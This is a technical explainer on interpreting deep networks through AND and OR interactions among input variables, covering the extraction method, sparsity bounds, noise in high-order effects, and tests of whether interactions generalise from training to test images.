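# Interactions among input variables as an account of generalisation and overfitting in deep networks

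## What are interactions among input variables?

An interaction among input variables is a contribution that a set of inputs makes jointly to a neural network's output. It is what remains of the set's effect after subtracting the effects of all its smaller subsets. In a photograph of a bird, the beak patch and the wing patch may each slightly raise the network's score for the right species. If the two together raise it by more than the sum of their separate effects, the excess is an interaction. For any single picture, the network's output exactly equals the sum of all such contributions. A line of research, most of it from Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, builds on this fact to explain overfitting by distinguishing interactions that carry over from the training data to unseen data from those that do not.

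### Image classification and overfitting

An image classifier takes a picture and outputs a probability for each class on a fixed list, such as 200 bird species. A deep neural network computes these probabilities through a long chain of simple arithmetic steps. The constants in these steps are called weights, and there are often millions of them. Training starts from random weights and gradually adjusts them to lower the loss on a collection of labelled pictures. The usual loss for one picture is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the true class. This loss is about 0.06 when p is 0.94, 0.69 when p is 0.5, and 4.6 when p is 0.01. The training loss is the average over the training pictures, and the test loss is the average over pictures not used in training.

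Early in training, the training loss and test loss usually fall together. A large network can then keep lowering the training loss by fitting peculiarities of the training pictures, such as a chance combination of branch and sky behind one bird. This doesn't improve its predictions on new pictures and may make them worse. This is overfitting, and its usual sign is the loss gap, the test loss minus the training loss. In *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) count training as normal while the gap stays near zero and as overfitting once the gap begins to grow. But the gap is a single number for the whole network, so it measures how much the network overfits without showing which of the things it has learned are responsible.

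### Masked samples and the number to explain

Tracing an output back to parts of a picture requires a way to remove parts. The research treats a picture as a short list of input variables, usually image patches, that can each be masked. Masking a variable replaces its contents with a baseline value that carries no information about the picture. For a picture x with n variables, x_T is the masked sample in which the variables in the set T keep their contents and all the others take their baseline values. The fully masked picture is x_∅. Since each variable is either visible or masked, there are 2^n masked samples, or 1,024 for ten patches.

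Choosing an uninformative value is partly a matter of judgement. Cheng and colleagues fill a masked patch with the average colour of all pixels in all images. In *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026) let the network compute its early-layer features and then overwrite the patch's block of features with a fixed vector. In *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*, which brought this method to deep networks, Ren, Li and colleagues (2021) call the choice of the best baseline an open problem. The choice is a concern because few photographs contain a flat grey square in the middle of a wing, so part of a network's response to a masked sample may be a response to the masking.

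The decomposition also needs a single number to decompose, and most of these papers use the log odds of the true class:

v = log(p / (1 − p))

The log odds v is 0 when p is 0.5, positive above that and negative below. It keeps changing near certainty, where the probability flattens out. When p rises from 0.99 to 0.999, an increase of only 0.009, v rises by 2.3. Solving for p gives p = 1/(1 + e^(−v)), so the loss on the picture is log(1 + e^(−v)), and any contribution that raises v lowers the loss.

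### AND interactions

The AND interaction of a set S of variables is

I(S) = Σ over T⊆S of (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(x_T)

where |S| is the number of variables in S. The sum runs over every subset of S, from the empty set up to S itself, and the sign depends on how many members of S are missing from T: plus for an even number, minus for an odd one. For one variable i, the formula reduces to v(x_{i}) − v(x_∅), the change when that patch alone becomes visible. For a pair it is the output with both visible, minus the two outputs with one visible, plus the output with neither. The last term is there because each single-patch output already includes the fully masked output, so the subtraction has removed it once too often. Larger sets follow the same bookkeeping.

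Interactions are so named because their effect depends on several input variables being present together. *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a face, where an interaction might join the patches with the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The interaction affects the output only when all three are visible, so masking any one of them removes the whole effect.

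The order of an interaction is the number of variables in S, and this literature uses it as the measure of complexity. An interaction of order m combines 2^m different outputs of the network. Order may not match what a person would find complicated. Zhou and colleagues compare a small ball covering a few pixels with a large ball covering many. People find both equally simple, but for a network the large ball is a relation among far more variables. Order therefore depends on how finely one divides the image. If each patch is split into four, an effect that one patch carried alone may become an interaction among four patches.

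The formula is much older than deep learning. In a cooperative game, players form coalitions, and each coalition has a worth, the amount it can earn by itself. Harsanyi (1963), in *A simplified bargaining model for the n-person cooperative game*, worked with the dividend of a coalition, which is the surplus it creates beyond what its sub-coalitions already account for. Dehez (2015), in *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values*, traces the idea to an earlier paper of Harsanyi's from 1959, and the underlying algebra to Lloyd Shapley's work of 1953. If patches replace players and log odds replace earnings, the dividend becomes the AND interaction, which is why many papers call it the Harsanyi dividend or Harsanyi interaction. The empty coalition in a game has a worth of zero, whereas a network's output on a fully masked picture is rarely zero, so some papers keep v(x_∅) as a separate constant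 and others subtract it from every output before computing the interactions.

### An example with three patches

The table below uses invented outputs for a picture of a bird cut into three patches, the beak (b), wing (w) and background (g). The output v is 0 when all three patches are masked. The last column is the sum of the interactions of every set whose patches are all visible.

| Visible patches | Output v | Probability p | Interaction I of that set | Sum of the effects present |
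|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 1.0 | 0.73 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| w | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| g | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| b, w | 3.0 | 0.95 | 1.5 | 1.0 + 0.5 + 1.5 = 3.0 |
| b, g | 1.2 | 0.77 | 0 | 1.0 + 0.2 + 0 = 1.2 |
| w, g | 0.7 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.5 + 0.2 + 0 = 0.7 |
| b, w, g | 2.8 | 0.94 | −0.4 | 1.0 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 1.5 + 0 + 0 − 0.4 = 2.8 |

The beak and the wing have an interaction of 3 − 1 − 0.5 + 0 = 1.5. Separately they would account for 1.5 of the output, and together they produce 3. The beak and the background have none, since 1.2 − 1 − 0.2 + 0 = 0: each adds what it would have added without the other. The same goes for the wing and the background, where 0.7 − 0.5 − 0.2 + 0 = 0. For all three patches the formula gives

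I(bwg) = 2.8 − 3 − 1.2 − 0.7 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.2 − 0 = −0.4

The interaction is −0.4 because the background raises the output by 0.2 on its own but lowers it by 0.2, from 3.0 to 2.8, when the beak and wing are both visible. In *shapiq*, a software package for computing such quantities, Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues (2024) describe a positive value as synergy among the variables and a negative one as redundancy.

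One can also write the whole table as a short polynomial. Let z_b be 1 when the beak is visible and 0 when it is masked, and likewise for the other two patches. Then

v = z_b + 0.5 z_w + 0.2 z_g + 1.5 z_b z_w − 0.4 z_b z_w z_g

Each interaction is the coefficient of one term, and its order is the number of variables in that term. A product of zeros and ones equals 1 only when every factor is 1, which is the same AND condition.

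More familiar explanations of a classifier give each patch a single score. The Shapley value, the best known of these scores, divides every interaction equally among its members, a result that Dehez credits to Harsanyi. In the example, the beak receives 1 + 1.5/2 − 0.4/3, or about 1.62, the wing about 1.12 and the background about 0.07. These also add up to 2.8. But the background's score is positive, although masking it in the full picture would raise the output, and the scores do not show the strong joint effect of beak and wing.

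Interaction values also depend on the scale used for the output. Beak and background have no interaction in log odds, but the same formula gives about −0.01 when applied to probabilities. This is because probability rises more slowly as it approaches 1, so the two together raise it slightly less than the sum of their separate effects. An interaction is therefore always relative to a particular network, picture, masking method and output.

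### OR interactions

An OR interaction is an effect that appears when at least one variable in a set is visible. Suppose that either the beak or the wing is enough to identify the species, so that v is 2 with the beak, 2 with the wing and 2 with both. Describing this with AND interactions takes three effects: +2 for the beak, +2 for the wing and −2 for the pair, to cancel the double count. A single OR interaction with an effect of 2 describes the same outputs.

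The difference grows with the size of the set. If any one of ten patches is enough, the single OR effect becomes 1,023 AND effects of equal magnitude, with signs that alternate from one order to the next. An analysis using only AND effects would then find a complicated structure of largely cancelling effects, even though the rule is simple. Most recent papers therefore allow both AND and OR interactions. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which applies the method to language models, treats an OR interaction as an AND interaction with the masked and visible states exchanged.

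Allowing both kinds of effect gives twice as many effects as there are outputs to match (2^n), so many different lists of effects fit equally well. Researchers choose among these lists with an optimisation that favours effects concentrated in a few sets.

### Why the effects always add up

The last column of the table agrees with the outputs in every row, and it would have done so for any other outputs. The general statement, which the papers call universal matching, is that for every set T of visible variables

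v(x_T) = Σ over S⊆T of I(S)

with I(∅) = v(x_∅). To prove it, put the definition of I(S) into the right-hand side. This gives a double sum, over the sets S inside T and the sets L inside S. Now collect the terms by L. Each output v(x_L) appears once for every set S that lies between L and T, with the sign (−1)^(|S|−|L|). Let d be the number of variables in T but not in L. A set S between the two consists of L plus some k of those d variables, and there are "d choose k" ways to pick them, so the total coefficient of v(x_L) is

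Σ from k=0 to d of (d choose k)(−1)^k = (1 − 1)^d

This coefficient is 0 for every d above zero. When d is zero, L is T itself and the coefficient is 1, so only v(x_T) remains.

The AND effects are also the only numbers that satisfy these equations. The fully masked output fixes I(∅), each single-patch output then fixes one effect of order one, each two-patch output fixes one effect of order two, and so on. In the example, eight outputs determine eight effects, from which the outputs can be recovered. The decomposition is therefore a change of coordinates and does not by itself compress the outputs.

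The proof applies to any function that assigns a number to each subset of a finite set, so it does not depend on the function being a network or on any training. Muschalik and colleagues state the result for every cooperative game. *Coalition Free Energy and Adaptive Precision in Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2026) works through the same cancellation for groups of cooperating agents, and *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (2026) applies the identity to the value of retrieved memories.

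The identity holds even for outputs that no sensible bird classifier would produce. Swapping two outputs in the example makes the background alone give 3 and the beak and wing together give 0.2. The effects become 1 for the beak, 0.5 for the wing, 3 for the background, −1.3 for beak and wing, −2.8 for beak and background, −2.8 for wing and background, and 5.2 for all three. They still sum to 2.8 and reproduce every row. An untrained network with random weights also satisfies the identity, and Cheng and colleagues regard the interactions in such a network as pure noise.

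Ren and colleagues make a claim that recurs in the literature, that the matching theorem guarantees their decomposition is faithful to the network's inference logic. The theorem does guarantee that the decomposition reproduces the network's outputs on all 2^n masked samples, which the usual methods that give one score per patch cannot do. But it is no evidence that the network computes those outputs by detecting a beak, detecting a wing and combining the two, because the theorem would also hold for a network that did none of this. Zhang and colleagues are more careful in their 2026 paper, where they write that AND and OR interactions are one possible representation among others, and that the resulting explanation is not fully equivalent to the function the network models.

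So the identity alone contains no information about learning. That information has to come from facts about the effects that could have been different. One candidate is the number of sizeable effects. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2023) proves that only a few interactions have sizeable effects, but this proof needs assumptions about how the network behaves on masked pictures, while the identity holds without conditions. Another candidate is whether an effect recurs in other pictures, since generalisation is about other pictures and the identity covers only the masked versions of one.

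Zhou and colleagues built a research programme on this second possibility. If a network's output is a sum of interactions, one can check separately whether each interaction also appears on unseen data, and treat the network's generalisation as the combined generalisation of its interactions. In the bird example, the effect of 1.5 for beak and wing might appear again in most new photographs of the species, while the effect of −0.4 that involves the background might depend on one particular branch in one training picture. Overfitting would then be the growth of interactions like the second, which one could in principle list, whereas the loss gap measures only their combined effect on the loss.

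## How are interactions extracted from an image classifier, and how few are there?

Extracting the interactions for the three-patch bird took only eight outputs and some subtraction. For a real classifier, it takes about a thousand outputs per picture and an optimisation that divides each output between AND and OR effects. *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (Li and Zhang, 2023) sets out the algorithm, which later papers use with small changes.

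### The extraction procedure

Extracting interactions starts with choosing the variables. Zhang and colleagues, whose 2026 paper covers the widest range of networks, choose them from a feature map, the grid of numbers that an early layer computes from the image. They divide the map into a 5×5 grid of blocks, use the ten with the highest average activation as variables, and never mask the other fifteen. Cheng and colleagues pick ten image patches at random. For handwritten digits, Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs*, use eight patches of 3×3 pixels on the strokes of the digit, because the black background carries no information.

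Next the network processes every masked sample. With ten variables, each picture takes 2^10 = 1,024 forward passes (runs of the network on one input). Zhang and colleagues analyse 1,000 pictures, so each network needs about a million passes. With all 25 blocks as variables, a single picture would take 33.5 million. Chen and colleagues report an average of 27 seconds per digit image for a pair of small networks. The computation doubles with each added variable, as Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) note it also does for exact Shapley values. In the same paper, *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, they point to approximation methods that reduce the computation.

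Each output v(x_T) then splits into two parts:

v_and(x_T) = 0.5 v(x_T) + γ_T

v_or(x_T) = 0.5 v(x_T) − γ_T

The two parts add up to v(x_T) whatever the number γ_T is. The AND formula, applied to v_and instead of v, gives the AND effects. For any set S with at least one member, the OR effect is

I_or(S) = −Σ over T⊆S of (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v_or(x_{N∖T})

where N is the set of all variables and N∖T is everything outside T. In the earlier case where either the beak or the wing is enough, with the whole output in the OR part, the OR effect of the pair is −(0 − 2 − 2 + 2) = 2, and the same formula gives 0 for the beak alone and for the wing alone.

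There is one γ for each masked sample, so the split has 1,024 free numbers. The algorithm chooses them to minimise the sum of the absolute values of all AND and OR effects, a penalty known in statistics as the lasso, which tends to push many effects to zero. Chen and colleagues illustrate the choice with a function of five variables that are each 0 or 1:

f = x₁x₂x₃ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₄ + (x₄ or x₅)

Three AND effects and one OR effect describe it, and their absolute values sum to 4. AND effects alone can also describe it if "x₄ or x₅" is written as x₄ + x₅ − x₄x₅, but this takes six effects whose absolute values sum to 6. The description with the OR effect therefore has the lower loss. In practice, Li and Zhang start with every γ at zero and improve the split step by step.

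The procedure also needs a tolerance, which lets the sum of effects miss each output slightly, and a threshold above which an effect counts as salient. Zhang and colleagues set both to 2% of the average change in output between the fully masked picture and the complete one. Cheng and colleagues use the same threshold, but Chen and colleagues use 5% of the largest effect in the same input, as do Ren and colleagues in their 2023 sparsity proof. Under the 5% rule, one dominant effect can raise the threshold enough to exclude many others. Counts from different papers are therefore only roughly comparable.

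### The number of salient interactions

Zhang and colleagues applied the procedure to four convolutional image classifiers (VGG-16 and three sizes of ResNet), a range of language models, and PointNet, which recognises three-dimensional objects from clouds of points. The models averaged between 10.2 and 79.1 salient interactions per input. The image and language models had ten variables and therefore 2^11 = 2,048 candidate interactions, half of them AND and half OR. PointNet had nine variables and therefore 1,024 candidates. The count was fairly stable across language models with half a billion to 14 billion weights, so it does not seem to be peculiar to small networks. Other papers give figures of the same order. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite a typical range of 50 to 150 in their study of image classifiers, *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?*

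A short list of effects would be of little use if the many small effects it left out added up to something large. To check this, Zhang and colleagues kept only the 100 strongest effects for each input, added a constant, and predicted the output on every masked sample. The predictions had an R² of 0.997, so they accounted for 99.7% of the variation in the outputs, with a typical error of about 5% of the outputs' standard deviation. The exact identity uses 1,024 effects to reproduce 1,024 outputs, but about a tenth as many reproduce them almost as well. Because the effects were calculated from the same outputs they predict, the R² measures how far those outputs can be compressed, not how well the effects would predict outputs for new pictures.

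Patch size seems to have little effect on the number of interactions, at least on simple images. Ren and colleagues enlarged the patches on handwritten digits from 3×3 to 5×5 and 7×7 pixels and found that the interactions were about equally sparse.

### Do the same interactions recur in other pictures?

A picture could have a short list of interactions that shares nothing with the list of any other picture. Ren and colleagues argue that this can't happen on a large scale, because the network would then have to encode an enormous number of different patterns. But a large network might be able to encode that many, so whether pictures share interactions has to be measured.

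Zhang and colleagues compared interactions across pictures in two sets of objects. One was 50 photographs of faces with eyeglasses from the CelebA dataset, and the other was 100 motorbikes from ShapeNet, a dataset of three-dimensional objects. They marked nine parts of each object, such as the nose, the mouth and each eye in the faces, because the comparison needs variables that mean the same thing in every picture of a set. Dividing pictures into blocks doesn't provide such variables. The seventh block of one bird photograph may show a different part of the bird from the seventh block of another, for example because the bird faces the other way.

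They then put the interactions that were most often salient into a dictionary and computed what share of each object's salient interactions it contained. A dictionary of 100 interactions covered an average of 83.0% for the faces and 68.7% for the motorbikes. Nine parts give 1,024 candidate AND and OR effects, so 100 candidates drawn at random would cover about 10%.

This is good evidence that the lists overlap, but weaker evidence that the network has learned particular combinations such as "eyes and nose". Nine parts have 45 subsets with one or two members, which makes 90 AND and OR effects, so a dictionary of 100 could hold all of them. If most faces had salient effects of nearly every kind at these low orders, coverage would be high without any special combination recurring. The measure also counts an interaction as covered even if it raises the output for one face and lowers it for another.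 And Zhang and colleagues tested the dictionary on the same objects they used to build it.

### Why there might be so few

Zhang and colleagues explain sparsity by the way the average output changes as more of the picture becomes visible. Let v̄(k) be the output averaged over all masked samples with exactly k visible variables, on a scale where the fully masked picture has output 0 and the complete picture has at most 1. Their explanation needs two criteria:

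- **Monotonicity:** v̄(k) rises with k, so the network is on average more confident when it has more to go on.
- **Smoothness:** the increase from one k to the next changes only gradually. Formally, |v̄(k+2) − 2v̄(k+1) + v̄(k)| ≤ C/n, where n is the number of variables and C is a constant.

Neither criterion applies to single masked samples. In the three-patch example, the averages rise from 0 to 0.57, 1.63 and 2.8, even though adding the background to the beak and wing lowers the output. Zhang and colleagues report that both criteria hold for most inputs in the networks they tested.

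The averages constrain the interactions because every set of m variables is fully visible in the same share of the samples with k visible variables, namely (k choose m)/(n choose m). If A(m) is the sum of all AND effects of order m, signs included, then with AND effects alone

v̄(k) = Σ over m of A(m) × (k choose m)/(n choose m)

In the example, A(1) is 1.7 and A(2) is 1.5, so v̄(2) = 1.7 × 2/3 + 1.5 × 1/3 = 1.63, as expected. OR effects contribute similarly, but with different shares. Modest totals A(m) are usually enough to reproduce a smooth rising curve. Zhang and colleagues write M for the smallest sum of absolute values among all sets of totals that reproduce the curve within the tolerance ε.

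From M they get an upper bound U on the number of salient interactions:

U = M/(ηε)

Here η, which measures cancellation, is the sum of the absolute order totals divided by the sum of the absolute values of all the individual effects. It equals 1 if the effects of each order all have the same sign, and 0 if they cancel completely. If K effects have absolute values above ε, those values add up to more than Kε, so K is smaller than the sum of all absolute effects divided by ε. By the definition of η, the sum of all absolute effects equals the sum of the absolute order totals divided by η. Replacing the sum of the absolute order totals with M gives the bound, assuming the extracted interactions come close to the minimum.

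With M = 1, roughly what a curve that rises in equal steps needs, and ε = 0.02, the bound depends on cancellation as follows:

| Cancellation measure η | Upper bound U |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50 |
| 0.25 | 200 |
| 0.1 | 500 |
| 0.02 | 2,500 |

The last value exceeds the 2,048 candidates, so that bound excludes none of them. For image classifiers, Zhang and colleagues measured an average η of 0.247, with η above 0.1 for 86.9% of inputs. Language models had less cancellation, with an average η of 0.376 and η above 0.1 for more than 96.6% of inputs.

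The two criteria do not imply these measurements. A network could have hundreds of fifth-order effects, half positive and half negative, that add up to zero. They would leave every average v̄(k) unchanged, so both criteria could hold even if the interactions were not sparse. Computing η also requires all the individual effects, and anyone who has those can count the salient ones directly. The bound helps explain why smooth average behaviour and limited cancellation go with few interactions, but it does not predict the number independently, and it is loosest for inputs on which positive and negative effects offset each other. Li and colleagues find such offsetting in image classifiers, where about half of the high-order interactions are positive and half are negative.

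Zhang and colleagues estimated M by simulation. For each combination of n, C and ε, they drew 10,000 random curves that satisfied the criteria, computed M for each, and reported the 95th percentile. The reported M is therefore large enough for most such curves, but a few could need a larger one.

### The earlier proof

The 2023 proof by Ren and colleagues covers only AND interactions and requires three conditions. First, the average output must be monotonic. Second, all interactions above a certain order must be zero. Third, when masking reduces the number of visible variables from m to m′, at least a fraction (m′/m)^p of the average output must remain. Halving the number of visible variables must therefore leave at least half the average output if p = 1, and at least 35% if p = 1.5.

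Under these conditions the number of salient interactions of each order grows at most like n^(p+δ)/(τη), where τ is the threshold, η now measures cancellation within that order, and δ is a correction to the exponent. The newer argument replaces the cap on order and the condition on p with a smoothness condition, and also covers OR interactions. This is an improvement, because ruling out high-order interactions assumes part of what needs explaining. In the experiments, however, Ren and colleagues used ten variables and set the cap at nine, so it excluded only the interaction among all ten. Both versions of the bound have the cancellation measure in the denominator.

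Ren and colleagues compared their bound with counts from three language models and a small network trained on tabular data:

| Network | Salient AND interactions (average) | Upper bound (average) |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 29 | 198 |
| LLaMA-7B | 51 | 293 |
| Aquila-7B | 30 | 184 |
| Small network, tabular data | 54 | 229 |

There were 1,024 candidates for each language-model input, so the bound is informative but several times too high. The monotonicity condition held for 84.5% to 89.9% of the sentences. The sentences that didn't meet it had more interactions (for LLaMA-7B, an average of 80 instead of 51), but still few compared with the number of candidates. This fits the idea that monotonicity favours sparsity, but suggests that sparsity does not depend on it entirely.

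The exponent is also measured. Ren and colleagues found p between about 0.9 and 1.5. *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning* (2024) gives a growth rate of n^κ/τ with κ between 0.9 and 1.2, while Cheng and colleagues cite exponents of 1.5 to 2. For ten variables, n^κ would be about 8 to 16 with exponents of 0.9 to 1.2 and about 32 to 100 with exponents of 1.5 to 2, before any constant factors.

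Some functions have no sparse description of this kind. Ren and colleagues trained a small network to tell whether a string of ten binary digits contained an odd or even number of ones. It reached 100% accuracy on its training examples, but p was between 9.9 and 19.7, far outside the range in which the proof gives a useful bound. If even one digit is masked, the remaining digits don't determine the answer. Recognising a bird is different, because a picture with one wing covered usually still shows a bird. Ren and colleagues conclude that sparsity depends more on the task than on the network's architecture. Sparsity alone therefore does not show that a network generalises, since a network that has memorised its training pictures may also respond smoothly when parts of them are masked.

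### How much of the sparsity comes from the method

The extraction minimises the sum of absolute effects by adjusting 1,024 free numbers, so some sparsity is bound to result. There are 2,048 effects and 1,024 outputs to match, and a standard result in linear optimisation guarantees an optimal solution with at most 1,024 nonzero effects. For arbitrary outputs, the penalty is therefore only sure to eliminate half of the effects. The tolerance and the threshold remove more, but an average of 79 or fewer is so far below 1,024 that the networks' outputs must themselves be unusually regular. The counts in the table above also support this because they come from AND interactions alone, where there is no γ to adjust, although a tolerance for small errors still helped to reduce them.

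The free γ affects which interactions are extracted more than how many. Chen and colleagues ran the extraction twice on the same language model and sentence, starting from different random values of γ, and compared the 100 strongest effects of each kind. The two runs shared 10.9% of the AND interactions and 16.2% of the OR interactions for the smaller of two BERT models, and 17.8% and 20.9% for the larger. Ten variables give 1,024 candidates, and two random sets of 100 would share about 10%. Many of the 100 may be weak effects whose ranking changes easily, but the overlaps were all below 30%, so even the 30 strongest effects were not all the same in both runs.

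Chen and colleagues suggest that the runs reached two different local minima of the loss. This can't be quite right, because the loss is a sum of absolute values of linear expressions in γ and is therefore convex, so every local minimum is also a global one. Either the optimisation stopped too early or several splits share the lowest loss. Such ties do exist. For a single patch, AND and OR mean the same thing, so an effect of 1.0 could be all AND, or 0.7 AND and 0.3 OR, with the same total. Starting every γ at zero, as Li and Zhang do, makes the split repeatable but does not make it the correct one. This matters because explaining overfitting depends more on which interactions carry over to new data than on how many interactions there are.

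The restriction to ten variables also affects what the effects mean. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting explanation covers only the selected variables. In the study by Zhang and colleagues the other fifteen blocks are always visible, so any AND interaction between a selected block and some of those fifteen appears as an effect of the selected block alone. In general, the AND effect of a set S in the ten-block analysis equals the sum of the effects of S together with every possible subset of the fifteen visible blocks:

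I₁₀(S) = Σ over B⊆R of I₂₅(S ∪ B)

Here R is the set of fifteen blocks that are never masked, so the sum has 2^15 = 32,768 terms. An interaction that appears to be of order one may therefore include contributions of order up to sixteen. Its order measures complexity only relative to the chosen blocks, and the count of 10.2 to 79.1 does not apply to the whole picture. Chen and colleagues tested language without hidden variables, using every token of 15-token sentences as a variable, and found that the salient interactions still matched the outputs on all the masked sentences.

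The choice of blocks probably also matters. The ten most active blocks are likely to lie on the bird, while ten random patches may include several of empty sky. An average over random patches therefore mixes the effects of the bird and its surroundings.

Finally, the effects depend on the baseline value. Of the 1,024 outputs for a picture, 1,023 have at least one masked variable, so a new baseline can change every output except that of the complete picture. A third baseline, besides the average colour and the fixed feature vector described earlier, is the black that Chen and colleagues use for digits, which matches the real background. The number of salient interactions is small with all three, but the same interactions may not be salient with each. The methods also remove different information. In a convolutional network, features near the edge of a block contain information from pixels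 in neighbouring patches, so overwriting one block leaves some of its patch's content in the blocks beside it.

### Noise in high-order interactions

High-order interactions have a further weakness, which follows from their definition. An AND effect of order m adds and subtracts 2^m outputs. Suppose that each output contains a small independent error with variance σ². Variances of independent errors add up whether one adds or subtracts the outputs, so

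variance of I(S) = 2^m σ²

and the standard deviation is 2^(m/2) σ. For an interaction among ten variables this is 32 times the standard deviation of the error in a single output. Chen and colleagues prove the same result for OR interactions. A trained network gives the same output each time it processes the same input, so "error" here means small irregularities in how it responds to masked pictures. These may not be fully independent, and the formula is then only an approximation.

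The next table shows the effect that such errors would have alone, without correction. It assumes ten variables, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1% of the average output change, and the usual 2% threshold.

| Order | Number of sets | Standard deviation of the effect | Expected number above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.4% | 2 |
| 2 | 45 | 2.0% | 14 |
| 4 | 210 | 4.0% | 130 |
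| 6 | 210 | 8.0% | 169 |
| 8 | 45 | 16.0% | 41 |
| 10 | 1 | 32.0% | 1 |

Over all ten orders, about 700 of the 1,023 AND effects would count as salient without reflecting any real interaction. Most of these would have middle orders, because most sets of variables are of middle size.

The tolerance solves this problem. Li and Zhang let the optimisation shift each output slightly before it computes the effects, by up to 5% of the difference between the outputs for the complete and the fully masked picture. Ren and colleagues allow 4% and Chen and colleagues 2%. This works because an error in one output spreads to many effects. In an analysis with AND effects only, an error in the output for the beak alone enters all 512 effects whose sets contain the beak. Shifting that output back removes the error from all 512, which lowers the loss considerably. The threshold then removes most of what is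 left. The measured counts are far below 700 because they are taken after this correction.

But the optimisation can remove small, real features of the network as well as errors. Li and Zhang describe the tolerance as a trade-off between faithfulness and conciseness. The correction can erase any pattern of interactions that changes no output by more than the tolerance, even if the individual effects in it are large and offset one another. One can defend this because such a pattern hardly affects any prediction. However, the correction removes only part of any irregularity larger than the tolerance. If an output is off by 3% and the tolerance is 2%, at least 1% remains, and independent remainders of that size would again give a tenth-order effect a standard deviation of 32%. A high-order interaction therefore needs stronger evidence than a low-order one of the same size before one can treat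 it as learned by the network.

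## When does an interaction count as generalisable?

A classifier generalises if it is about as accurate on new pictures as on its training pictures. A single interaction has no accuracy of its own, because it is one term in a sum, so researchers need another way to decide whether it generalises. In *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (2023), Li and Zhang acknowledged that interactions were not guaranteed to be meaningful concepts. They proposed that meaningful ones should recur in other pictures of the same class and in other networks. Later papers turned this proposal into three different tests, and an interaction can pass one and fail another.

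### Similarity between training and test images

Zhou and colleagues compare the average effects of interactions in training images with those in test images. They take one class and one order m at a time. For each set of m variables, they average the effect over all training images of the class, and then do the same for the test images. This gives two lists of averages, which they split into positive and negative parts. An average of 0.4 becomes 0.4 in the positive part and 0 in the negative part, and an average of −0.3 becomes 0 and 0.3. The similarity of the two lists is the Jaccard ratio

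similarity = Σ min(aᵢ, bᵢ) / Σ max(aᵢ, bᵢ)

where aᵢ and bᵢ are matching entries for the training and test images, and the sums run over both parts. The ratio is 1 if all the averages agree and 0 if no set has an effect of the same sign in both lists. The next table works through invented averages for the three pairs of patches in the bird example.

| Pair | Training average | Test average | Added to Σ min | Added to Σ max |
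|---|---|---|---|---|
| beak, wing | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| beak, background | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 |
| wing, background | −0.3 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Total | | | 1.3 | 2.4 |

The similarity is 1.3/2.4, or about 0.54. The effect of beak and background changes sign, so with the split it adds nothing to the numerator and both of its absolute values to the denominator.

The score describes a population of interactions. In the example, all three pairs share the score of 0.54, although the beak and wing pair carries over well and the other two carry over badly. Averaging can also hide inconsistency. If an interaction has an effect of +2 in half of the pictures and −2 in the other half, its average is zero in both lists, so it drops out of the ratio despite having a large effect on every picture. A test for overfitting should ideally catch such effects.

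Sampling error also affects the ratio. With few images per class, the averages differ by chance, which lowers the minimum relative to the maximum. Even a network that treated training and test images exactly alike would therefore score below 1. If all the true averages were zero and the lists contained only normally distributed errors of equal variance, the ratio would be about 0.17. Random errors are larger in high-order effects, so they could lower the similarity at high orders even if the true averages matched. Comparing two random halves of the training images would show how much of the shortfall comes from sampling.

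The averages also require each variable to mean the same thing in every sample. This is true of tabular data, where each variable is a column such as age. Zhou and colleagues ran the test on two tabular datasets, one of census records and one about television news, and on handwritten digits, which occupy roughly the same part of each image. In bird photographs, however, the same patch may show a beak in one image and sky in another. The ratio could still be high, because the training and test averages would mix beaks and sky in the same proportions, but it would not show that any particular combination of parts had recurred. Hand-labelled parts, like those of Zhang and colleagues, solve the problem but take time to produce.

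### Transfer to a reference network

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, wanted a verdict on each individual interaction. Searching many test samples for every interaction would cost too much, so they train a second network on the test data and give both networks the same picture. This reference network, which they call the baseline DNN, stands in for the test data. A salient interaction S of the first network, the target network, passes if the reference network also has a salient effect for S with the same sign:

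G(S) = 1 if |I_ref(S)| > τ and I(S) × I_ref(S) > 0, and 0 otherwise

Here I(S) is the effect in the target network, I_ref(S) is the effect in the reference network, and τ is the salience threshold. He and colleagues compare AND effects only with AND effects, and OR effects only with OR effects.

The next table applies the test to the AND effects from the earlier bird picture, with invented values for the reference network. The threshold is 0.056, which is 2% of the output change of 2.8.

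| Interaction | Target network | Reference network | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| beak | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| wing | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 |
| background | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0 (too weak) |
| beak, wing | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
| beak, wing, background | −0.4 | 0.3 | 0 (opposite sign) |

Three of the five interactions in the example count as generalisable. He et al. summarise a picture by the strength of its generalisable interactions instead of their number. They divide the summed absolute effects of these interactions by the summed absolute effects of all salient interactions, which here gives 3.0/3.6, or 83%.

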